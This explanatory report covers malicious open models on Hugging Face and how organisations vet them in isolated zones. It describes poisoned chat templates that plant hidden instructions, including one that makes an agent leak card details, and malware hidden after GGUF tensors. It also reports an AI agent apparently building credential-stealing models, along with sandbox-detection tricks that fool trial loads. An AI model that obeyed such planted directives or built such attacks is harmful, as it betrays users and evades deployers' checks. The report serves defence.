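The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Larger models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families did worse under attack than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow hidden ones more faithfully, but they acknowledge that the data show only a correlation.

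In a second experiment, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included it in about 90% of cases when instructed to show it openly, 81% when instructed to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when instructed to encode it. No model produced the address without the attack.

The researchers repeated the tests on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. The comparison covered only three of the 18 models, but the result is plausible for the others because each engine applies the same template before the model processes any input.

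A person has to act on a wrong answer or a bad link, but an AI agent, a model connected to tools such as a web browser, can act by itself. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a model whose template reacted to the words on a payment form. In all four trials with the form, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models and 19% with a third. A defence that marks off untrusted documents made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction came from the template, not a document.

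### Who checks the template

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They documented the scan of one model, and it finished without a warning. Hugging Face's scanners search model files for known malware, unsafe deserialization and other problems, and this model's template contained only permitted Jinja2 and English sentences.

When the researchers reported the attack in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, said users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither position is unreasonable alone, but together they leave the checking to users, most of whom don't know that a template can contain more than formatting.

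Templates are readable text, so an organisation can compare the one it downloaded with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work across a whole hub, because many people change templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. They also describe a scanner that would look for templates that test the user's words and then insert an instruction, but warn that an attacker could disguise this pattern.

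Both objections carry less weight for an organisation vetting one model, because it has only a few differences to read and disguised text in a formatting rule is itself a reason to reject the file. Even a hub has far fewer templates to check than files. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the format used in these experiments, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

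### Bytes that no loader reads

GGUF packs a whole model into one file, usually with the weights rounded so that they take up less space. The original developers often don't publish their models in this form, so volunteers convert them, and users end up trusting a second stranger as well as the first. The specification from ggml, the software library that GGUF serves, sets out the order of the contents:

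1. A header, with a marker that identifies the format, the version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata, a list of named values. The chat template is one of them, stored as text.
3. A table of tensors, giving each one's name, dimensions, number type and offset, which is its distance from the start of the weight data.
4. Padding, so that the weight data starts at a round position, by default a multiple of 32 bytes.
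5. The weight data.

The header has no field for the file's length. A loader uses the table to calculate where each tensor begins and ends, and reads only those bytes.

Suppose the header, metadata and table take up 1,000 bytes. The weight data then starts at byte 1,024, the next multiple of 32. One tensor has offset 0 and takes up 4,096 bytes, and the other has offset 4,096 and takes up 2,048, so the weight data ends at 1,024 + 4,096 + 2,048 = 7,168 bytes. If the file is 10,000 bytes long, the last 2,832 belong to no tensor. The model loads and produces the same output with or without them, and an attacker can put a complete program there. Real files run to gigabytes, so nobody would notice the extra bytes.

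A Safetensors loader rejects a file unless its tensors account for every byte of the data, according to the library's documentation on docs.rs. This rule prevents polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once and may be read differently by different programs. Safetensors did not always have this protection. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an attacker could add arbitrary data to the end of a Safetensors file without making it invalid.

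Bytes after the last tensor do nothing by themselves. Someone or something has to read them back from the disk and start them.

### A command for the user to run

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes model files whose template contains an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copies and runs the command, it extracts a Windows program from the end of the model file and starts it.

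Such a model arguably contains no malicious code, if that means code that runs when the model loads. The template only adds text, as templates do, and the loader never accesses the Windows program. A trial load in a secure development zone would show nothing unusual, because the harm begins only when a person runs a command.

But this definition makes the answer depend on how the model is used. If an organisation connects the same file to an agent that can run commands, the agent may carry out the instruction without any person deciding. The people vetting a model often don't know how their colleagues will use it later, so they need a verdict that holds with or without a person deciding. The user's decision is also less free than it looks, because a strange command in an answer seems to be the model's advice, whereas in the model's description the user could see that the publisher wrote it.

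A more sensible definition of malicious content covers anything a publisher or distributor puts in a repository to make the computer, the model or the user act against the deployer's interests. The agencies' phrase "malicious code or properties" is broad enough for this, although their scanning instruction mentions only code.

The broader definition is harder to apply, because a file doesn't show its publisher's intentions. Honest publishers also use templates to add instructions that users don't see. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates containing safety rules, which, combined with a matching system prompt, raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests by 12.5% on average. A scanner therefore can't treat hidden instructions as proof of an attack. It would have to judge their content, which is much harder than searching for a dangerous function.

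The Windows program is easier to find because a tool can add up the tensor sizes, as in the example above, and report any file that continues past the last tensor. The tool doesn't need to recognise the program, so it works even when the program is compressed and has none of the signatures that antivirus software looks for, as in one of the files that Düzgün examined.

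## Malicious models found on public hubs

Attackers have already tried most of these methods on Hugging Face. In March 2024, a month before the agencies published their advice, Goodin (2024) reported in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* that the security company JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads to the site that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded. Some installed backdoors in the older sense of a secret way into a computer, rather than secret behaviour in a model.

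In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described malicious models it named nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and carry out the commands it receives. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the victim's computer starts the connection. The pickles in these models were broken, but the malicious code could still run before the loader reached the fault.

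*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) documents a newer example, found on 30 March 2026. The repository, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, was presented as a Qwen2 language model but held no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet examined it. The file's size was a warning sign, since the weights of even a small language model take up hundreds of megabytes. Given the account name, the publisher may have been testing something rather than seeking victims, but loading the file still gave a stranger control of the user's computer.

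### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the trending list

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer discovered a malicious imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. As HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains, the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The one real difference was an instruction to run a file named `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. On a Windows machine, the attack then went as follows:

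1. The Python script created a dummy model and printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums.
2. This function fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing pieces of text, and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command language, in a hidden window. If anything failed, the script suppressed the error.
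3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft Defender to ignore the next program and launched that program through a scheduled task. The task's name imitated the updater of Microsoft's Edge browser, and the script deleted the task two seconds after running it.
4. The last program was an infostealer, which means malware that collects valuable data and sends it off. It took browser passwords and cookies, Discord tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, saved logins for file servers and screenshots of every monitor.

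The user started the attack by hand, so it did not need malicious code in the weights, a pickle file or `trust_remote_code`. The command was stored outside the repository, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing any published file. Someone reading `loader.py` could find the request to JSON Keeper but not the infostealer.

The infostealer looked for debuggers and for signs of a virtual machine, including VirtualBox, VMware, QEMU and Xen. It also checked for a small disk, a small screen, little memory and few processors, all of which are common on machines set up for testing. Malware that finds such signs can stop running, so inspection in an isolated environment may miss its malicious behavior. In this case, the hidden PowerShell window, the download and the Defender exception all came before the checks and left traces, and HiddenLayer recorded the infostealer sending data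 from a sandbox. A Linux machine would have shown much less, because there the PowerShell call failed silently after the request to JSON Keeper.

The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 had names that combined an adjective, a noun and digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence that the downloads were inflated is more indirect, and nobody has published an estimate of how many real people ran the script. A model's popularity is therefore a weak reason to trust it.

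HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from another account, anthfu. The script fetched its command from the same JSON Keeper page. The repositories' names referred to sought-after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The account had uploaded all six on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer published its findings.

It remains uncertain who was behind the campaign. One of its servers had also distributed a program that contacted a server used in an attack on npm, the main hub for JavaScript packages. That attack used the ValleyRAT malware, which The Hacker News links to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are "possibly linked", and a shared server is not enough evidence to claim much more.

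### Thirteen repositories and an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported a campaign that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a fake language model containing the same credential stealer in more than one place:

- The configuration's `auto_map` entry pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`.
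- Two pickle files held a second and third copy of the code. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks them.
- The chat template tried to break out of the template language and run code. Transformers confines templates and blocks this, but some inference servers do not.

A user with current software was therefore at risk only from the custom code. Once running, the stealer read the process's environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and access keys. It also read any token for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It then saved what it found as a new file in one of the attacker's Hugging Face repositories. An organisation that downloads models from Hugging Face has to let its machines reach the site, so a firewall that allows traffic only to listed sites would probably have let the stolen data out too. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from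 the hub but not write to it.

The computer that created the code was also the first to run it, 14 seconds after the upload. The stolen data included the attacker's own OpenAI key, database password and task list, which JFrog used to identify ARTEX, an offensive security agent running on GPT-5.4, with high confidence. The leak is strong evidence of where the test took place, but weaker evidence of how closely a person was directing the agent. Nobody has identified that person.

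Five hours later the account, now under another name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model contained only custom code, with no weights and no pickle file for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The code searched for folders and database settings that appear to belong to one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

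### Five models in a scan of the whole hub

Two days later Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the GGUF files with a hidden Windows program, along with three other malicious models. Two accounts had published the five. The account Mir2k built its attack in stages. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) give the details:

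- On 22 November Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, presumably to catch early searches.
- On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two "uncensored" models. The Windows program was already at the end of each file, but the chat templates were clean.
- On 26 November it replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart, adding the instruction to print the PowerShell command that starts the program. The first version of the command looked in a fixed download folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file.

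A team that vetted one of these models on 25 November would have seen a normal template and, in a trial load, a normal model. If the team always fetched the latest version, the next day it would have received the template that starts the trojan. Keeping the tested version would have left the trojan on its disk with nothing to start it. The early downloads are in this state, and deleting the repository from the hub does not remove them.

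The program, ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker watch and control a computer from afar. It checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before continuing. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it can steal passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, target two cryptocurrency wallets, and mine the currency Monero when the computer is idle. Chrome's newer encryption prevents part of the password theft. A scheduled task restarts the trojan every ten minutes. The trojan also marks its own process as critical, so ending that process crashes Windows.

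The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at AI agents. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Such a common phrase would trigger the template in many conversations, but the attack worked only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run PowerShell commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

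By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads. Mir2k's two had 1,488 and 458, and timdedid's three had 482 together. Faisal reports 2,807 downloads a day later, by which time Hugging Face had disabled the models. Some of the additional 379 may have come from researchers who had read about the case. Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. The number of infected computers is unknown, as KIberblick notes, and could be far smaller than the number of downloads, because people who downloaded Mir2k's models were infected only if they had the armed template and ran the command themselves.

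One copy survived the takedown. On 29 November, KIberblick found a timdedid model in Ollama's own model library, where it had 173 downloads. The editors did not download the model but compared the cryptographic hash in Ollama's listing with the one Düzgün had published, and the two matched. An organisation that learns of a malicious model should therefore search its storage by hash rather than by name.

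### Who found them, and how quickly

Outside researchers found the 2026 models, and Hugging Face removed them. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert for the five GGUF models while they were online. File size may be part of the reason, because the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion weights, which take up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits each.

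The time from upload to exposure ranged from a few hours to 13 days, so an organisation that refused any model less than a month old would have avoided all of these models without a scanner. That rule is easy to apply and probably a good one for models from unknown accounts. But Mir2k has shown that an attacker can publish a harmless version and change it later, so the waiting period has to restart with every new version. The rule also works only for malicious models that somebody else discovers during the wait, and the record does not include those that nobody has found.

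### What the published totals count

Security companies also publish much larger numbers, and to read them one has to keep four labels apart.

- **Malicious** describes the publisher's intent to harm users.
- **Unsafe** describes what a file could do. A pickle that imports a powerful function is unsafe even if its publisher is honest.
- **Suspicious** describes the state of the investigation. A tool has found a pattern with both harmless and harmful uses, and nobody has settled which one applies.
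- **Proof of concept** describes a demonstration, in which a researcher publishes a file to show that an attack or a bug exists.

Malicious intent and harmful effect don't always occur together. The AI agent's chat template was plainly malicious, but current versions of transformers make it harmless. JFrog notes the same of GGUF templates that try to run Python code, since the only publicly known way for them to succeed is through the old llama-cpp-python bug. A scanner that flags such a template correctly identifies what the file contains, but the template has no effect on an updated machine.

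People also mistake demonstrations for malicious files. In a Hugging Face discussion entitled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file as malicious. Its publisher replied that the file demonstrated a missing check in a program that reads such files, and that the repository was tagged and documented accordingly. The user apologised for not having verified this. If a scanner's makers count alarms without checking each one with the publisher, their total will include demonstrations.

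JFrog's yearly report for 2026 counts 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. *JFrog Report Surfaces Need for Rapid DevSecOps Change in AI Era* presents this count as part of an analysis of 18.2 billion artifacts, but those are files JFrog's customers manage on its platform, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of Hugging Face models that are malicious. CIO Influence lists the 495 models alongside 969 malicious "agent skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, not models.

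The count for the AI agent's campaign is 2 or 13, depending on whether it includes only the fake models meant for victims or every repository. Of the other 11 repositories, nine were malformed files that the agent used to probe a tokenizer loader, and two, loot and lootrepo, were for stolen data, judging by their names.

At the end of November, another group of attackers created at least 201 model repositories, some with fake pages and others empty, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The repositories were part of a campaign with 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which host demos. The pages sent visitors to GitHub and then to a fake download site, where they were told to paste a command that installed an infostealer. The repositories shouldn't count as malicious models, because no organisation would have imported a model from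 them.

### How rare malicious models are

Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal, so it allows a rough estimate of the rate. The table compares this estimate with two other counts.

| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 malicious models (Düzgün) | 226,310 GGUF repositories | about 1 in 45,000 |
| 5 malicious models (Düzgün) | 3,273,389 repositories of all kinds | about 1 in 655,000 |
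| 24 malicious templates (*Canary*) | 185,000 GGUF models | about 1 in 7,700 |
| 495 malicious models (JFrog) | 3,273,389 repositories of all kinds | about 1 in 6,600 |

The first row represents Düzgün's result most fairly, since all five models were GGUF files. The last row mixes two sources and probably two years, so it gives only an order of magnitude. *Canary*, a separate audit of GGUF templates, reports a rate about six times Düzgün's. Timing may explain some of the gap, but differences in definition probably explain more. *Canary* searches for templates that insert hidden instructions, suppress content or react to what the user typed, and honest publishers do some of these things too. It reports no false positives, but that depends on how one distinguishes a hidden instruction from a malicious one.

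The figure of 1 in 45,000 is a lower bound, because it counts only what Düzgün's tool could detect. The tool examines chat templates and the layout of GGUF files. It was not built to find malicious pickles, custom code or a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter repository. It would also miss a backdoor trained into the weights and malware written into their low bits (a technique Düzgün mentions), because neither changes the file's length or the template's text.

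The scan also covered only one day, 26 November. Hugging Face had removed the AI agent's repositories two days earlier, so no tool could have found them in a scan that day. A one-day scan misses many malicious models if they are short-lived. If each stays online for five days on average, which is in line with the cases above, five malicious models on a given day mean one new model a day, or about 365 a year. That is much closer to JFrog's 495 than it appears from the table, although the two counts cover different kinds of attack.

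The five models came from only two accounts, so one attacker more or fewer that week would have changed the rate considerably. The estimate for this kind of attack is no more exact than one model in some tens of thousands. That rate is still low enough that even a scanner with few false positives would raise mostly false alarms.

The rate per repository is only a starting point for an organisation estimating its risk, because organisations don't choose models at random. Among 100 randomly chosen GGUF repositories, the chance of at least one malicious model would be about 0.2% at Düzgün's rate and 1.3% at *Canary*'s. The risk is lower for a company that takes its models from the original developers' accounts, and higher for someone who wants an "uncensored" variant. KIberblick points out that all of the five malicious models Düzgün reported advertised such variants, which usually come from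 a third party because the original developer does not offer them.

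## What a secure development zone isolates, and how a model passes through it

In most of the 2026 attacks the malware did two things once it was running. It collected passwords and access keys from the computer, and it contacted a server outside. A secure development zone should leave such a program with nothing to collect and nobody to contact. The agencies never defined the zone, but these attacks suggest four things that it has to deny an imported model:

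- Credentials. The zone holds no passwords, access keys or login tokens, including those that a platform puts on every machine automatically. The stealer that JFrog attributed to an AI agent looked for exactly such a token.
- Internal data. Nobody keeps source code, customer records or the organisation's own models there, and testers use public or invented data.
- Other machines. The zone has no route to office computers or servers. A reverse shell would otherwise give an attacker a place inside the network from which to try the neighbouring machines.
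- Outgoing network access. The machine that loads the model can't connect to the internet, and that includes the model hub, because the same stealer used Hugging Face to store what it took.

The University of Oxford's staff checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, calls for trying a model out first in a sandbox that can't reach production systems, passwords or sensitive data. This covers the first three points of the definition but not outgoing connections.

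Blocking all network access would also prevent the model from being downloaded, so the zone is divided in two. One machine can reach the hub and downloads files but never loads them, and a second machine with no network connection loads them.

People often use "secure development zone" loosely for other arrangements, which differ from it as follows.

| Arrangement | What it is | How it differs from the zone |
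|---|---|---|
| Container | A way to run a program with its own view of files and processes on a shared operating system | It can serve as a wall of the zone, but by default it usually has network access, and it holds whatever passwords and folders its owner passes in |
| Quarantine store | Storage that holds files until someone releases them | Nothing runs there, so it can't show what loading does |
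| Staging environment | A close copy of production for final tests | It usually has working logins and connections to internal services |
| Air-gapped network | A network with no connection to any other | It stops data from leaving, but its machines may hold secrets and can infect one another |

A staging environment is the most tempting substitute because it already exists. It is also the worst, since engineers build it to resemble production.

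### One model's way through the zone

The 2024 guidance sets out no procedure, but a team can build one from that guidance, Oxford's checklist and commercial products made for the purpose. Suppose the team wants a language model with seven billion weights whose repository holds Safetensors files, a chat template and one Python file with custom code. The model could pass through the zone in eight steps.

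1. The team requests the model. HiddenLayer's *Securely introducing open source models into your organization* recommends blocking direct access to Hugging Face across the organisation and giving data scientists a request form instead. The form records who wants the model, which account published it and what the team plans to do with it. The request goes back if nobody can establish who the publisher is, or if the team has picked a stranger's copy of a model that the original developer also offers.
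2. A proxy, which is a server that handles all downloads, fetches the files. It asks for one fixed revision, not the latest version, and records the revision's identifier and each file's name, size and checksum. The model goes back if a checksum differs from the publisher's, if the weights are far too small for the model described, or if the repository contains a program that nobody can explain.
3. The proxy places the files in a quarantine store without loading them. Converting them to another format would already count as loading, and so would some previews. The store records when the files arrived and who has opened them since. If any file changes, the process starts again.
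4. A static scanner reads the files, and a person reads the Python file and the template. They record the scanner's version, its verdict on each file and any file on which it reached no verdict. A confirmed malicious file ends the process. A suspicious file needs a decision from a person, and so does a file without a verdict.
5. The zone creates a new virtual machine with the libraries that the organisation uses in production, copies the files in and disconnects the network. It then loads the model while a tracer records what the process does. The record also includes the library versions and any errors. The model goes back if the process tries to contact another computer, starts another program or touches files that loading does not require. Afterwards the zone deletes the machine.
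6. In another new machine, testers give the model ordinary questions and tasks like those it will have in use. If it will control an agent, they connect it to imitation tools. They record the inputs, outputs and settings, and keep the tracer running. Unexplained links or commands in the answers send the model back, as does accuracy far below what the publisher reports.
7. A named person approves the model for a particular use, with particular library versions and settings, and records the reasons. That person refuses if an alarm remains unexplained or if the team's plans have changed since the tests.
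8. The organisation copies the files to its internal registry, the only place from which production machines may download models. It compares the checksums with those from the download, and any difference stops the transfer.

The copy in the last step should come from the quarantine store, not from a test machine, where code that ran during the trial load could have altered the files. The approval covers only one revision. When an organisation updates a model, NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before redeployment, so each new version goes back to the first step.

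Commercial quarantine stores differ in what they hold by default. According to CNews' *AppSec Solutions разработали систему, которая решает проблему скрытых угроз в ML-моделях*, the Russian product AppSec.Track quarantines every model requested from Hugging Face and analyses it there without running it. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* gives an example policy that quarantines a model only if Hugging Face's own scan data indicates unsafe content. The log keeps the full scan output, which helps whoever decides what to do with the model. But a model that Hugging Face has not yet scanned would not match this rule, and the fake Qwen2 model spent at least part of its three days online without complete scan results, so holding every model until a check has finished is the safer default.

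AppSec.Track also checks the libraries that a model needs against a database of known vulnerabilities. Its product manager told CNews that the product does not rescan a model after it has entered the organisation. This saves time, but the model keeps its original scan result even after scanners are updated to detect a new attack. The 2024 guidance recommends continuous scanning, although it gives tampering as the reason.

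### Containers, virtual machines and the GPU

There are three ways to isolate the trial load. One is an ordinary container, where the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. The kernel gives each container its own view of files and processes, but a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up containers can let a program escape.

A hardened container still shares the kernel but gives the program fewer permissions. The program typically runs as an ordinary user, can't change its system files and may make only certain requests to the kernel. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that seccomp, a common Linux filter for these requests, can hardly distinguish harmless from harmful uses of the same request, such as opening two different files.

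A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that provides this hardware, usually gives an attacker less to exploit than a full kernel does.

The 2024 guidance mentions hardened containers and virtual machines as if either were enough. But *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a critical flaw in how containers get access to a GPU, the processor on which most large models run, and concludes that containers are "not a strong security barrier". Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

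A container can't use a GPU without help from outside. On NVIDIA hardware, this help comes from the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs small programs called hooks on the host, the computer that runs the containers. The hooks connect each new container to the GPU and its drivers, and they need high privileges to do so. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, worked like this:

1. An attacker builds a container image, the template from which a container starts. The image includes a malicious library and sets an environment variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux programs load a chosen library first.
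2. When someone starts the container, the toolkit runs its hook on the host. The hook inherits the variable from the image.
3. The hook's working folder is the container's own file system, so it finds the malicious library there and loads it.
4. The library now runs with full control of the host.

The attacker needed only three lines in the file that defines the image. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

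AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an earlier flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-0132, through which a crafted image could reach the host's files in the toolkit's default configuration. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded a third, with a severity of 8.5. It is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the timing-dependent one in Diffusers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed.

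These advisories are only limited evidence against using containers to vet models. In the two older cases, the attack arrives in the container image, not in a model file. If an organisation builds its own image and copies the downloaded model into it, a pickle in that model cannot set the variables that the hook inherits. Running a publisher's ready-made image does give the publisher that control. For the newest flaw, it is unclear from the published description whether the attacker has to control the image. The reports on the malicious models of 2026 describe no container escapes. The advisories do show that connecting a container to the GPU requires privileged software on the host, and that researchers keep finding serious flaws in this software.

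The simplest answer is to do the trial load without a GPU. Loading mostly involves reading files and building objects, which an ordinary processor can do. Digregorio and colleagues measured their tracer on a laptop without using a GPU. They also found that the arithmetic of inference generates no requests to the operating system, so moving it to a GPU should add little to the record. However, loading without a GPU can require a lot of memory, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Malicious code could also check for a GPU and do nothing without one.

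Testing a large model's answers without a GPU can be extremely slow. An organisation can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine for that step. The host then doesn't need the container toolkit, but no other machine can use that GPU while it is assigned.

### What a tracer records

A program can calculate without involving the operating system, but it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A dynamic scanner loads the model, records the system calls and checks them for signs of malicious behavior, so it doesn't have to interpret the file format or work out how the attacker disguised the code.

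Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, built an early tool of this kind, which later papers call ModelTracer. It makes two recordings at once inside a Docker container, which protects the researchers' computer. Python's tracing function, `sys.settrace`, records the Python functions that run while the model loads. The Linux tool `strace` records system calls, because many libraries do part of their work in compiled code that `sys.settrace` can't trace.

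ModelTracer then searches both recordings for a short list of signs:

- `socket` and `connect`, the system calls that open a network connection;
- `execve`, which starts another program;
- `chmod`, which changes the permissions on a file;
- `exec` and `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code.

Casey and colleagues traced 12,973 models from Hugging Face with a tool that flagged 86 of them. The researchers examined each flagged model by hand and judged 14 to be malicious. Nine used the same code to open a reverse shell. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in the current folder, and one printed "pwnd!". These last five were probably experiments or demonstrations, which a comment in two of the browser files about being "extra sneaky" also suggests.

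The other 72 alarms were false. Each occurred because the process opened a connection to its own computer and closed it at once, apparently to test whether networking worked. Digregorio and colleagues later traced a similar alarm to a library that Hugging Face's software imports during loading, rather than to the model file. Five out of six alarms were false, but only one model in about 150 triggered any alarm, and someone who had seen this harmless pattern once could have dismissed the rest quickly.

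To look for malicious models that the tool had missed, the researchers examined a random sample of 383 by hand and found none. This result is still compatible with roughly 100 missed models among the 12,973 (0.8%), because a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### From forbidden actions to expected ones

ModelTracer's list of signs is a denylist, so it misses any attack that shows none of them. For example, a payload could add the attacker's key to the file that controls remote logins using only ordinary file operations. Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach with RE-MOAT, a tool that lists what a model is expected to do and raises an alarm at anything else.

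Allowlists suit models because the same library loads any two PyTorch models and makes nearly the same requests each time, even if the models have learned very different things. They would hardly work for software in general, because programs such as text editors and web browsers legitimately do very different things. The researchers therefore wrote one allowlist for each combination of a framework *f* (such as PyTorch) and a phase *p* (such as loading or inference). RE-MOAT flags any action *a* that is not in E(*f*, *p*), the set of expected actions. An action consists of an operation and its target, so reading the model file is a different action from writing to it or reading the system's list of user accounts.

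To build the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst checked each new action before adding it, to make sure an attacker couldn't exploit the exception. The finished lists have 4 to 21 entries each. RE-MOAT also completes the library's start-up work before it begins recording, which prevents false alarms like the 72 that ModelTracer raised.

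The researchers then collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025, and could analyse 77,974 of them. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and all 23 contained malicious behaviour, from operating-system commands to reverse shells. That is about one file in 3,400, a much higher rate than Düzgün's one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, presumably partly because many of these files are in formats that can carry code.

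RE-MOAT raised no false alarms among nearly 78,000 files, which makes dynamic scanning look practical for routine use. The researchers inspected only the flagged files, so we don't know how many malicious files it missed. In this survey, they also traced only the loading phase and skipped files larger than 16 gibibytes.

### What a trial load can miss

The agencies advise inspecting models in isolation, but this may miss malicious code. A trial load shows only how the model behaves in one run on one machine, and the code may behave differently elsewhere.

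Malicious code in a model may not run when the model is loaded. Digregorio and colleagues tested four TensorAbuse attacks from earlier research, in which a model misuses TensorFlow's legitimate functions. One sends a private login key to the attacker, and another installs the attacker's key. All four act only when the model processes an input, so a trial that ends after loading would record nothing unusual. RE-MOAT detected them because it also traced inference.

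A payload can also activate only under a rarer condition, such as a particular date or a random number. If it acts at random in one load out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* loads is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18% for 20 loads. Repeated loading helps a little in this case, but not at all if the payload depends on something that is always absent from the zone, such as a working internet connection.

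The operating system used for inspection matters too. Digregorio and colleagues had to exclude three known malicious models from a test because the payloads relied on a Windows-only Python module and the test machines ran Linux. An organisation that inspects models on Linux servers but lets staff use them on Windows laptops can miss the same kind of payload.

Library versions also matter. Many of the attacks in the RE-MOAT tests exploit bugs in particular versions of Keras or PyTorch, and the researchers had to install vulnerable versions or switch off later protections to reproduce them. Such a model may be harmless in a zone with fully updated software but still put a production server with an older version at risk. This is why the trial load uses the same versions as production and the approval is tied to those versions.

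Missing libraries are the most common obstacle. A model that needs a library the zone lacks may stop with an error before any malicious code runs. Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 files, 12% of the total, for this reason. When Casey and colleagues inserted a test payload into other people's models, most failures came from missing libraries or wrong versions. An attacker could exploit this by making a model depend on an obscure library. An organisation that vets one model at a time shouldn't treat a failed load as a pass. It can install the missing library in the zone and try again, which a survey of a whole hub can't easily do.

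Malicious code can also check whether it is running on a test machine, as the infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter attack did. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues wrote that they had built no countermeasures into RE-MOAT because they knew of no model files that make such checks. By November, Mir2k had published GGUF files with a hidden trojan that makes them.

A clean trial load is thus good evidence that a model contains no crude payload, and most of the payloads researchers have found so far are crude. It is weak evidence that the model contains no payload from an attacker who expected the trial.

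### What isolation still provides

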